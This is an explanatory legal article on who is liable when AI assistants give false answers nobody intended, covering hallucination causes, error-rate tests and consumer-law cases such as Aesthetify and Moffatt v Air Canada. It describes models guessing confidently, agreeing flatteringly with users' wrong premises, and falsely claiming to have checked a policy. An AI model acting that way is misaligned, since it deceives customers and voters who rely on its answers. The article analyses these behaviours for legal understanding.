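# Legal accountability for misleading AI outputs when no one intended to deceive

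## How a false statement can be made without anyone meaning it

Legal accountability for misleading AI outputs concerns who is legally responsible, and under which rules, when an AI system gives someone a false belief that no person intended to create. The systems at issue are assistants, which are programs that use a language model to answer questions in ordinary language. An assistant usually involves two firms. The developer builds the model or the assistant and may also offer it directly to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The deployer, which courts often call the operator, offers an assistant to its own customers. A statement is misleading if it is likely to give its audience a false belief, whatever the speaker meant.

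Lawmakers and judges had rules for unintended falsehoods long before AI assistants existed. Consumer protection law mostly ignores intent. Environmental marketing rules require a business to have proof of a green claim before making it. In securities law, which governs what companies tell investors, fraud depends on state of mind, so courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. The same assistant can therefore be treated differently under each of these three areas of law.

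### The heater

A publicly listed retailer runs an assistant on its website. The model comes from another firm, and the retailer has connected it to its own product pages and policies. A customer asks about an electric heater, and the assistant replies that the heater is "carbon neutral" and that she can return it within 60 days. The return period is actually 14 days, and nothing in the retailer's records supports the carbon-neutral claim. Later the same day, a shareholder asks the assistant about the company's environmental standards, and it wrongly answers that all the retailer's products are certified.

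No employee wrote or approved any of these sentences, and nobody at either firm knew that the assistant would produce them. If a shop clerk had told the customer "60 days", a lawyer could ask what the clerk knew and why he said it, but no clerk was involved here. Looking for a motive in the software does not help either. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, describe models as lacking intent or feeling. They count "hallucinate", the usual word for a model's fluent falsehoods, among the field's terms of art, and warn that such words, borrowed from human experience, can lead people to imagine a human thought process behind the output. The same caution applies to "guess", which is hard to avoid in what follows and means that the model produced a specific answer although its training gave it little basis for preferring that answer to others.

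### How a model arrives at "60 days"

Given the words so far, a language model computes how likely each possible continuation is, and the software picks one, adds it and repeats. Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers until its probabilities fit an enormous body of text. In post-training, they adjust them again so that the model answers questions usefully. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false answers to both stages.

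"Why Language Models Hallucinate" bases its argument about pretraining on a sorting task, in which the model's probabilities are used to separate true statements in the training text from an equal number of random errors. Producing only true statements is at least as hard as sorting them, because a system that could do the first could also do the second. A freshly pretrained model's error rate is therefore at least about twice its missorting rate, provided that wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match real frequencies, as pretraining tends to make them. Models sort spellings well and seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns, but a private person's birthday follows none. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the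 model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. These results hold even if the training text contains no errors, and real training text contains many.

A language model can learn spelling from consistent patterns, but a shop's return period is an arbitrary fact, like a person's birthday. Thousands of shops publish one, the periods differ, and no rule links a shop's name to the right figure. Pretraining rewards likely text. "Within 60 days" is a likely way to finish a sentence about returns, and "carbon neutral" is a likely description of a modern heater in marketing copy, so a model can produce either phrase even when it is false.

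Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions, and to some extent it does. But developers compare their models on public tests, and most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave some. In one of their trials, a leading open model was told to state a birthday only if known, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

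Human raters' preferences also make false statements more likely. Post-training relies heavily on these raters, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention earns more reward than an admission of ignorance. Raters also favour answers that agree with them, according to the survey of causes in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). If a customer types "I have 60 days to return this, don't I?", the assistant may wrongly agree.

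The usual remedy in business is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the retailer's files and gives the model the relevant passages before it answers. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this method reduced false answers, but they give two reasons why it does not eliminate them. When the search finds nothing clear, a model that has learned to guess will still guess. A model can also contradict the text in front of it. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", one model answered two or three in ten separate trials, though a later model that worked through the letters one by one counted reliably.

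The documents a chatbot draws on can also be wrong, as when the retailer has not deleted an old returns page. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots on addresses in every US county. Many errors in the more than 3,000 resulting guides came from websites that contained false information and appeared to be partly AI-generated. Significant errors occurred even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged for trusted election data.

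Researchers disagree about whether some rate of falsehood is unavoidable, which matters for fault because it is hard to blame a firm for what it could not have prevented. *The System Hallucination Scale* reports a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed list of questions, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". The two positions are partly compatible, because a system can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, but a shop's assistant that declined half of all questions would be less useful for selling products.

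Someone therefore sets how confident a model must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues propose tests that state this threshold openly. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. Developers have started to score models this way, but give this little weight. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, gives 5% of its main index to avoiding false answers on its knowledge test and 10% to getting answers right on the same test.

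### How often it happens

On that knowledge test, the "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Because the rate excludes questions answered correctly, these figures do not mean that about six in ten of all answers were false.

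Suppose a model answers 60 questions in 100 correctly. At a rate of 59%, it gets about 24 of the other 40 wrong and declines 16. At a rate of 4%, it gets two wrong and declines 38. The second rate is also real. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a report in the Chinese business press, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its stronger successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Astra came second for correct answers on the same test, so a model that knows more evidently doesn't always guess less. A retailer choosing between models is therefore also choosing, perhaps without realizing it, how often its customers will get an invented answer when they might have got none.

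A second measurement is closer to the retailer's situation. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections, run by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that Gardner founded. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. On those questions, Anthropic's Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

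Voting rules, like return policies, go out of date. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, they are local details that change with every election, and a source that was right last time may be wrong now. In one case, Claude gave voters in a Michigan district registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

The nonprofit also counted the answers that could mislead a voter, for example by causing someone to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. These made up 5.9% of answers, less than half the share that contained errors. This figure is more useful to a lawyer than the overall error rate, because a false statement that changes nobody's behaviour is a lesser problem in life and often in law. The "60 days" error is plainly one that could mislead a voter.

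*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) brought these figures to NPR's national audience, but OpenAI and Anthropic contested parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The nonprofit is also an advocate on the issue, and Gardner wants AI systems that cannot get simple facts right to stop supplying them. Neither test involved a shop, and an assistant with a short, well-organized set of documents may do far better. Still, an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day and is right 99% of the time gives 100 wrong answers daily, and the firm deploying it has no list of which ones they were.

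### Degrees of fault

Lawyers grade a wrongdoer's state of mind on a scale whose lowest step requires no fault. The differences between steps are easiest to see when the false statement stays the same. For example, a grocer might sell a jar labeled "no nuts" that contains nuts.

| Degree | What it takes | The grocer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The false label is enough; intent, knowledge and care are irrelevant | Checked the recipe with the supplier, who had changed it without telling anyone |
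| Negligence | Less care than a reasonable person would take | Never looked at the supplier's ingredient list |
| Recklessness | Awareness of a serious risk, and going ahead regardless | Heard from an employee that nuts might have got into the batch, and sold it without checking |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the statement is false | Knows about the nuts, but finds reprinting the labels too much trouble |
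| Intent | The aim of deceiving | Prints the label so that people who avoid nuts will buy the jar |

The retailer's 60-day answer could fall almost anywhere on this scale, depending on facts that the customer cannot see. If the retailer tested the assistant thoroughly on returns before launch and found nothing wrong, it would be liable only under strict liability. If nobody tested it on returns, that looks like negligence. If complaints about wrong return periods accumulate and the manager in charge decides not to look into them, that is recklessness or close to it. A manager who reads a transcript containing the 60-day promise and leaves the assistant running acts with knowledge. Intent would require someone to instruct the assistant to promise 60 days in order to close sales, which would be ordinary fraud.

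An assistant's false answer can be hard to place on the scale, because the retailer's managers may know from published tests or their own that a certain share of answers will be false, without knowing whether a particular customer's answer is one of them. Knowing the error rate is not the same as knowing that a statement is false, but it does not make the firm innocent either. A firm that has seen a high rate, has a cheap way to lower it and does nothing seems closer to reckless than unlucky. How courts should treat this statistical knowledge is unsettled, and the question matters most where the law requires scienter, the guilty state of mind in fraud.

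### By the assistant, or about it

Firms make statements about their assistants, which are easily confused with statements by the assistants because both can mislead the same customer. If the retailer's home page includes the line "Our assistant always gives you the correct returns policy", a person wrote that line, a colleague probably approved it, and both could have checked it against test results first. An investigator can ask them what they knew. The same is true when a developer advertises a low error rate to the retailer. The software is only the subject of these claims, so the usual questions about who made them and what those people knew can be answered in the usual way.

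One sentence can also combine the two. If the assistant had added "I have checked this against our current policy" without checking, it would have made a false statement about itself. No person would have written that statement, and it would have given the customer a reason to believe the 60-day figure.

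## Why consumer law does not ask what the speaker intended

If the customer with the heater sued the retailer for fraud over the 60-day answer, she would probably lose. Under English common law, which most English-speaking countries inherited, a false statement is fraud only if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. The House of Lords settled this in 1889 in *Derry v Peek*. A tram company's directors had told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. That right depended on official consent, which the directors expected but the authorities mostly refused. An investor who had relied on the statement to buy shares lost his case because the directors had believed it was true.

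Consumer protection statutes mostly do not require proof that the speaker intended to deceive. Liability depends on the effect a statement is likely to have on its audience, so a court can decide the case without finding out what anyone at the company believed. The main tests in the United States, Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom differ in wording, but none requires whoever brings the case to prove the speaker's state of mind.

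### The four tests

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", wording that the FTC (2016), the federal consumer protection agency, repeats in a later policy statement. The working definition of "deceptive" comes from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress after reviewing its own decisions and those of the courts. It has three elements:

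- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
- It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it.

The FTC does not have to prove that a seller intended to deceive, and good intentions are no defence. Evidence of intent can still help the agency's case. The FTC presumes that a reading of an advertisement is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and infers that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to make it.

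Australia's test is shorter. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to be. In 2011 it replaced section 52 of the Trade Practices Act 1974, which used almost the same words. Pengilley (2012), in *Unconscionable and Misleading Conduct*, calls the older section "simplicity itself". Section 18 has no express materiality requirement, and competitors can sue under it as well as consumers.

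A 1982 High Court case between two furniture companies settled the point about intent. Puxu sued its competitor Parkdale for selling lounge suites that looked very similar to Puxu's own distinctive range, according to Case Judgments' *Parkdale Custom Built Furniture Pty Ltd v Puxu Pty Ltd*. Chief Justice Gibbs explained that a company can act honestly and reasonably and still face an injunction and damages under section 52, because liability does not depend on fault. Puxu still lost, because Parkdale had put its own labels on its furniture and the court expected people spending that much on a lounge suite to look at the label.

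Three years later the High Court held that a company can break section 52 without intending to mislead anyone, but that an individual is liable for taking part only if he knows the essential facts. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Yorke v Lucas* (2014) summarizes the ruling.

The European Union's rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states have written into their national laws. Article 5 bans unfair commercial practices. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of "professional diligence", roughly the skill and care that people can reasonably expect of a trader, and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Misleading practices, as defined in Articles 6 and 7, are also unfair under Article 5.

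Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it meets two conditions. It must contain false information, or be likely to deceive the average consumer even though the information is correct, about a listed subject such as the product's main characteristics, its price, the trader's commitments or the consumer's rights. It must also be likely to cause the consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Article 7 covers misleading omissions.

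The United Kingdom kept this scheme after leaving the EU and restated it in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025. Under sections 225 and 226, a trader acts unfairly by giving false or misleading information that is likely to change the average consumer's transactional decision. The information can relate to a product, a trader or anything else relevant to such a decision. A lack of professional diligence is a separate ground of liability, so a regulator who proves that information was misleading does not also have to prove carelessness.

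| Test | Whose understanding counts | Must the statement matter to a decision? | Where intent can still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 5 | A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances | Yes | As evidence of a claim's meaning and importance |
| Australia, section 18 | Ordinary and reasonable members of the audience | Not expressly, but damages require a loss that the conduct caused | In penalties under neighbouring sections |
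| EU, Articles 5 to 7 | The average consumer | Yes | In penalties under national law |
| UK, sections 225 and 226 | The average consumer | Yes | In penalties |

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so American customers depend on state statutes, which vary. New York's general ban on deceptive practices requires neither intent nor reliance, though the customer must show that the deception injured her. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2021 that the state's catch-all ban on deceptive conduct imposes strict liability, but a private plaintiff must still show that she justifiably relied on the statement. In Illinois, the seller must have intended the customer to rely on its statement, which is much easier to show than an intent to deceive. A retailer that puts an assistant on its website to answer questions presumably does intend customers to rely on the answers. Colorado's ban on false claims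 about a product's characteristics or benefits covers only sellers who act knowingly or recklessly, so a customer who could win a case over the 60-day answer in New York might lose it there.

### One customer, one wrong digit

The closest European parallel to the heater case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *UPC Magyarország* (2015), which did not involve AI. Mr Szabó, a Hungarian cable television subscriber, wanted to cancel his contract on the last day he had already paid for. His invoice did not show the period it covered, so he asked UPC, which told him he had paid until 10 February 2011. The correct date was 10 January, and someone had apparently typed a 2 instead of a 1. Szabó cancelled with effect from the date UPC had given him, and the company billed him 5,243 forints, less than €20, for the extra weeks. By then he was also paying another provider.

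The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints. A Budapest court cancelled the fine because the clerical error affected a single customer, UPC had not meant to mislead him, and he could have found the correct date elsewhere. Hungary's supreme court asked the Court of Justice whether one wrong answer to one person could be a "commercial practice".

The judges held that misinforming a single customer could fall under the directive. The directive covers "any act" or representation by a trader that is directly connected with selling or supplying a product, and it sets no minimum number of victims. If it did, Szabó would have had to find other customers whom UPC had misinformed, which an individual can hardly ever do. The judges called UPC's lack of intent "entirely irrelevant", since Article 11 lets courts order a trader to stop without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. They gave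 no weight to the small sum, or to the argument that Szabó could have checked the information. In their view, the directive is based on the assumption that traders know more than their customers, and it would protect customers poorly if they had to verify what traders told them.

According to Lexgo's *ECJ further extends scope of Unfair Commercial Practices Directive*, the judges departed from the opinion of Advocate General Wahl, the court's own legal adviser in the case. They also allowed national courts, when setting a penalty, to consider how often the trader made the mistake, whether it was deliberate and how much harm it did, so a single honest error can break the law but lead to only a small penalty.

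UPC could have avoided its mistake by rereading a letter, but the firm in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHS Tour Services GmbH contre Team4 Travel GmbH* (2013) had done nearly everything it could to avoid one. CHS and Team4 Travel, two travel agencies in Innsbruck, competed to sell ski holidays to British school groups. Team4's winter brochure described certain hotels as "exclusive", meaning that no other operator could offer them on the stated dates. Before signing contracts with the hotels, Team4's director had asked them whether any other operator had reserved rooms, and had made sure that they had no space for a second group. The contracts barred the hotels from releasing the rooms without Team4's written consent and set penalties for breach. The hotels breached the contracts by letting CHS reserve beds for the same dates, but Team4 did not know this when it sent out the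 brochure.

CHS asked the Austrian courts to stop Team4 from claiming exclusivity. The first court refused because it thought Team4's earlier, binding contracts with the hotels justified the claim. The appeal court refused because Team4 had shown professional diligence. Austria's supreme court leaned towards the appeal court's view and had a serious argument for it. Article 5 sets out a general test with two conditions, and Article 6 only spells out one kind of unfair practice, so Article 6 shouldn't remove one of those conditions without saying so.

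The Court of Justice disagreed, mainly because of the wording. Article 5 treats practices as unfair if they are misleading "as set out in" Articles 6 and 7, and Article 6 does not mention diligence. Its criteria all concern the consumer who receives the information, whereas diligence concerns the trader's conduct. The judges added that Article 6 would have no practical purpose if it required everything the general test already requires. A statement that meets the criteria in Article 6 is therefore unlawful however careful the trader was.

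CHS was asking for an order to stop Team4 making a false claim, so the result is less harsh on Team4 than it seems. Such an order makes sense however the falsehood came about, because a school choosing between the two agencies would be just as misinformed. The argument for ignoring how careful a firm was is weaker when the authorities want to punish it, and some laws then give careful businesses a defence.

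### An algorithm that misled

Both European cases concerned words that a person had written. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), much of the misleading came from software. Trivago's website compared hotel prices from many booking sites, which paid Trivago a fee whenever a visitor clicked on their offers. For each hotel, an algorithm picked one offer to display in large green type with white space around it, and placed the others in smaller grey type beside it or behind a button. The choice of green offer depended heavily on the size of the fee, and in 66.8% of listings that offer was more expensive than another available one.

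Some of the misleading statements were ordinary advertising. Trivago's television commercials promised "the ideal hotel for the best price", and the company admitted that they misled people about how easily the site would find the cheapest rates. Another claim, which no employee had written, matters more for AI assistants. Justice Moshinsky found that the site's layout conveyed to visitors that the green offer was either the cheapest or better in some other way. An algorithm, rather than an employee, chose which visitors saw an expensive room at a particular hotel, and it did so millions of times.

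In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal. Trivago had called no officer or employee to give evidence at the trial, but the court could still decide whether visitors to its site had been misled from the screens, expert evidence on how the algorithm worked, and a view of how an ordinary and reasonable person looking for a hotel online would understand the page.

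Intent came up again when the court set the penalty. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), Moshinsky found that Trivago had designed the site and the algorithm intentionally, "in the sense of not accidental". The regulator also wanted findings about the company's state of mind, but he considered them unnecessary and doubted that the evidence was sufficient. He still ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The company had proposed at most A$15 million and the regulator at least A$90 million.

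The penalty reflected the scale of the harm. Visitors had clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest, and the judge estimated that they overpaid by about A$30 million after cancellations. The regulator's announcement, *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers* (ACCC), gives about A$38 million. Trivago's net income from Australia over calendar years 2017 to 2019 was only about A$6.7 million. Section 18 carries no fines, so the judge imposed the penalty under two neighbouring sections. One prohibits false claims about prices, and the other prohibits conduct liable to mislead the public about services.

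*Trivago* is a strong precedent that a company can mislead through outputs no employee has reviewed, but it is a weaker guide to penalties for assistants. Trivago's algorithm did what its designers built it to do, and the company earned money from the result. An assistant that invents a return period is malfunctioning from the retailer's point of view, and the retailer may even lose money by it. That difference does not affect liability under section 18, but it should matter a great deal to a judge setting the penalty.

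### What still limits liability

Without a fault requirement, other elements of the tests have to keep trivial and silly complaints out of court.

Without an intent requirement, consumer law limits liability largely through materiality. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that even false information is misleading under the directive only if it is likely to change a transactional decision. The court read that phrase broadly, to cover the purchase itself and decisions directly related to it, such as entering a shop. If the retailer's assistant gives the wrong year for the company's founding, hardly anyone will buy or refuse a heater because of it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with information about safety, cost or a product's central characteristics, but it will consider evidence to the contrary.

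The law also limits liability by imagining a reasonable audience. The EU's average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The FTC's 1983 letter quotes an older decision that a bakery does not deceive anyone by using the name "Danish pastry", even if a few people believe that all of it comes from Denmark. The systems differ over how many people must be likely to misunderstand. For the FTC, misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough. In the *Trivago* appeal, Australian judges endorsed an earlier ruling that counting the people likely to be misled is at best superfluous, because the test is how reasonable members of the audience would respond.

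Puxu and Szabó had different outcomes on how much checking a company can expect of a reasonable person. Puxu lost because buyers could read a label, while Szabó won although he could have found the right date elsewhere. The two results can be reconciled because Parkdale's label was attached to the sofa that the buyer was inspecting, whereas Szabó had directly asked the company that ought to know and had received a direct answer. A customer who asks a shop's AI assistant about returns is much more like Szabó, though a warning beside the answer could complicate the comparison.

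The FTC generally does not pursue subjective claims about taste or appearance, or exaggerations that ordinary people do not take seriously. Context can make such exaggerations misleading. When one seller called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the agency refused to treat the phrase as harmless puffery because the rest of the advertisement made extravagant claims in earnest.

The speaker's state of mind does matter for opinions, since the FTC treats an opinion as deceptive if the speaker does not honestly hold it. That rule is hard to apply to an assistant that tells a customer "I think this is our best heater for a small room", because it may be that nobody holds that opinion. A regulator would do better to use another part of the same rule, under which an opinion is also deceptive if it misrepresents its basis or if a reasonable listener would take it to imply a fact, as "Most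 of our customers prefer this one" implies that someone has asked the customers.

Finally, the statement has to be made in the course of business. The EU and UK tests cover traders dealing with consumers, and the FTC's deception policy concerns commercial speech. In 1990, Australia's High Court held that a building foreman who gave a worker false information about the safety of a ventilation shaft had not acted "in trade or commerce". The foreman's employer was a business and the worker was badly hurt, but the conversation was internal to the job and had no trading character.

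### Three hard cases

Suppose a journalist who knows that the retailer's return period is 14 days tests its assistant and gets the answer "60 days." Nobody has relied on the answer, but the FTC's test requires only that a statement be likely to mislead, not that it has misled anyone. The EU result is probably the same, since in *UPC* the Court of Justice required only objectively wrong information "capable of adversely influencing" a decision.

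Australian law is less certain. When a business makes a statement to an identified person, courts there consider how someone with that person's position and knowledge would have understood it. A journalist who knows the truth is unlikely to be misled. Her transcript would still be useful evidence of what the assistant tells other people. She could not recover damages in any of these legal systems, because she has lost nothing.

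The second case is a forecast. The assistant tells a customer that the heater "will cut your heating bill by a third", but the next winter is so cold that her bill goes up. A prediction can fail without having been misleading when the seller made it. Under Australian law, a statement about the future counts as misleading if the person who made it had no reasonable grounds, and a business that offers no evidence of its grounds is presumed to have had none. The EU directive lists "the results to be expected from its use" among a product's main characteristics, so Article 6 also covers a promised saving. Under either rule, test data would help the retailer more than an honest belief in the forecast, which does not help much. If the assistant produced "a third" only because heater advertisements often contain such figures, the retailer will have trouble showing any grounds for it.

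The hardest case is a free assistant with nothing to sell. Being free does not by itself exempt it from consumer law. Trivago charged its visitors nothing and earned its money from booking sites, and the directive's definition of a product covers any service. But a volunteer who runs a gardening chatbot as a hobby, without advertising, is not acting in trade.

General-purpose assistants such as the free version of ChatGPT fall between these cases. Their developers are in business, but suppose such an assistant gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, as Claude did in Gardner's test of election answers, and she loses her chance to vote. That harm is serious, though it doesn't involve a decision about buying, keeping or paying for anything. The EU and UK tests therefore fit this case badly, as does the FTC's requirement that a claim affect the consumer's conduct regarding a product.

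Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law does not require intent to deceive, so it fits misleading AI outputs better than laws that do. However, the statute exempts much of what "information providers" such as newspapers and broadcasters publish in the course of their business, and an AI developer could readily argue that it is one too. Consumer law is therefore strongest when an assistant talks about its deployer's own goods and terms, and gets weaker as the conversation moves away from them.

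### The 60-day promise

The heater answer is near the strong end of that range, assuming that the assistant's answer counts as the retailer's own statement, which is a separate question. The answer was false, because the real period is 14 days. A business gave it on its own website, in reply to a customer's question about a product it sells. A reasonable person would have no reason to doubt it, since plenty of shops offer 60 days. The retailer could point out that the correct policy was on another page, but UPC made much the same argument and lost.

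Materiality is just as easy to show. The answer was an express claim, which the FTC presumes to be material, and it concerned what the customer could do if she disliked the product. Under the EU directive, it was false information about the trader's commitments and the consumer's rights. It makes little difference whether she asked before or after paying. A long return period makes an uncertain purchase less risky, and a customer who has already paid may leave the heater in its box until day 30, then find that she cannot return it. The directive defines transactional decisions to include keeping a product and exercising a contractual right, and the FTC's test also covers conduct other than buying.

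In Australia the regulator could also seek a fine, because section 29 separately bans false statements about a customer's rights and remedies. But in Colorado her claim could fail unless she showed that someone at the retailer had known of the problem or recklessly ignored it.

The retailer could reduce the damage by accepting the heater back on day 30. The FTC has treated failure to honour a money-back guarantee as deception in itself. It does not accept an honoured guarantee as a defence to misleading advertising, but it considers one when deciding whether to prosecute, and a regulator would probably view a refund here the same way. Whether the customer can insist on the 60 days as a term of her purchase depends on contract law, which the EU directive does not affect.

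If the assistant had instead answered "7 days", a customer on day 10 might have kept a heater she did not want because she thought it was too late to return it. That answer would put off some buyers and would not look like a sales trick, but it would be misleading under all four tests for the same reasons as "60 days".

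## Whose statement is it when an assistant answers?

The retailer can also argue that the software, not the company, told the customer with the heater "60 days." Strict liability for a misleading statement falls on whoever made it, so a court has to identify the speaker before it can apply the rule. Attribution is the step that makes an act, a statement or a piece of knowledge count as a company's own.

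A company can act only through others, and the law routinely treats what a clerk tells a customer as the company's own statement. Courts in Germany and Canada have also attributed an AI assistant's answers to the company whose website carried it, even though no employee gave those answers. Courts disagree about the harder cases, in which the software summarizes what third parties have published.

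### The beauty doctors' chatbot

Aesthetify, a German company, sells minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its managing directors, who appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, are doctors, but neither is a *Facharzt*, a doctor who has completed recognized specialist training and passed an examination in the field. A chatbot on the company's website answered questions and offered to book appointments.

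On 3 April 2025 a user asked the chatbot whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. The user then asked which specialist title they held, and it answered that both were specialists in aesthetic medicine. When the user next asked whether they were specialists, it called them specialists in aesthetic treatments. The last two titles do not exist in Germany. Each answer ended by asking whether the user wanted an appointment.

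A week later a consumer association sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The company switched the chatbot off and had it changed, adding an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" and a filter that suppressed that word in answers. Aesthetify admitted the mistake, which it called a regrettable technical oversight, but refused to sign a promise to pay a penalty if it happened again. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on every point.

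Aesthetify's main defence relied on the wording of Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which implements the EU ban on misleading practices. The Act covers commercial practices, which it defines as the conduct of a person for the benefit of a business. Aesthetify argued that the answers were nobody's conduct, because the chatbot produced them autonomously by calculating probabilities and no human decided what any individual answer would say. The company added that nobody could tell whether a given answer came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some mixture of these.

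The Hamm judges read "conduct" broadly enough to include the use of technical tools. They relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that generated contracts. A customer entered some information, and the software produced a document without human help. The Federal Court treated this as an act of the company behind the software. The Hamm judges saw no important legal difference between the contract generator and a chatbot. In both cases a company had decided to use the software and how to set it up, even though no human had decided on the particular output.

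The judges acknowledged a weak point in the comparison. The contract generator assembled passages that people had written and stored in a database, so somebody had once chosen almost every sentence, whereas nobody had ever written that Rick and Nick were specialists in aesthetic medicine. The judges replied that the generator, too, had handled each request entirely by itself, and that the chatbot had also drawn on material supplied to it. The point about supplied material doesn't help much, because both sides agreed that Aesthetify's web pages had never described the two directors as specialists. That leaves the idea that a company's decision to deploy a system can take the place of a decision about each answer. This is a choice about where responsibility should lie, which the contract generator case supports but doesn't quite require.

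The judges put more weight on control. They found that Aesthetify had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated, as shown by how easily the company stopped the false answers once it wanted to. The law firm Härting reads the judgment as setting two conditions for attribution, that the business is responsible for the tool and that it can exert sufficient influence over it.

The repair, a filter on one word, is weaker evidence of control than the judges suggested. It shows that Aesthetify could block a topic after learning that the topic caused trouble, but not that the company could make the chatbot accurate on every other topic. The filter presumably also blocks true answers about any employed doctors who really are specialists. But the court required only that Aesthetify could set the limits within which the chatbot answered and had done so, not that it controlled each answer.

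Aesthetify also invoked a more lenient rule for businesses whose facilities other people misuse. An online marketplace, for example, is liable for a seller's unlawful listing only if it breached a duty to check or intervene. The judges refused to apply this rule because a chatbot is not another person. In their view, Aesthetify itself had broken the law, though they added that it would have lost even under the lenient rule.

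Aesthetify said that an outside contractor, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot, but this did not help the company either. Under the Unfair Competition Act, a business is responsible for breaches by its employees and by those it commissions, so the contractor's decisions counted as Aesthetify's own.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop describing its directors by any of the three titles. Each culpable breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for the directors. The company must also pay the costs of the case and €260 for the warning letter. It had repaired the chatbot, but the court still issued the order because German courts presume that a breach may recur until the business promises to pay a penalty for repeating it. The association did not need to prove fault to get the order, but a court can fine Aesthetify for a future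 answer only if there was fault.

The Hamm court gave leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. In June 2026, the law firm CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), listed the judgment as not final, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) described the case as on appeal. Until the Federal Court rules, the judgment is persuasive in other German courts but does not bind them.

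### An airline's chatbot

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is very close to the heater example. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that he could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The same message linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the discount after the trip. Moffatt flew and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

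He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks* sets out the arguments. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but pointed out that the link had led to the correct policy. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal noted that the airline had not explained why. An explanation would have been difficult, since employers are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers at work.

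The tribunal also understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a "remarkable submission". A chatbot owns nothing and cannot be sued, so a customer who could claim only against the chatbot would have no remedy. The tribunal said it should have been obvious to Air Canada that it was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. He won about C$650 in damages.

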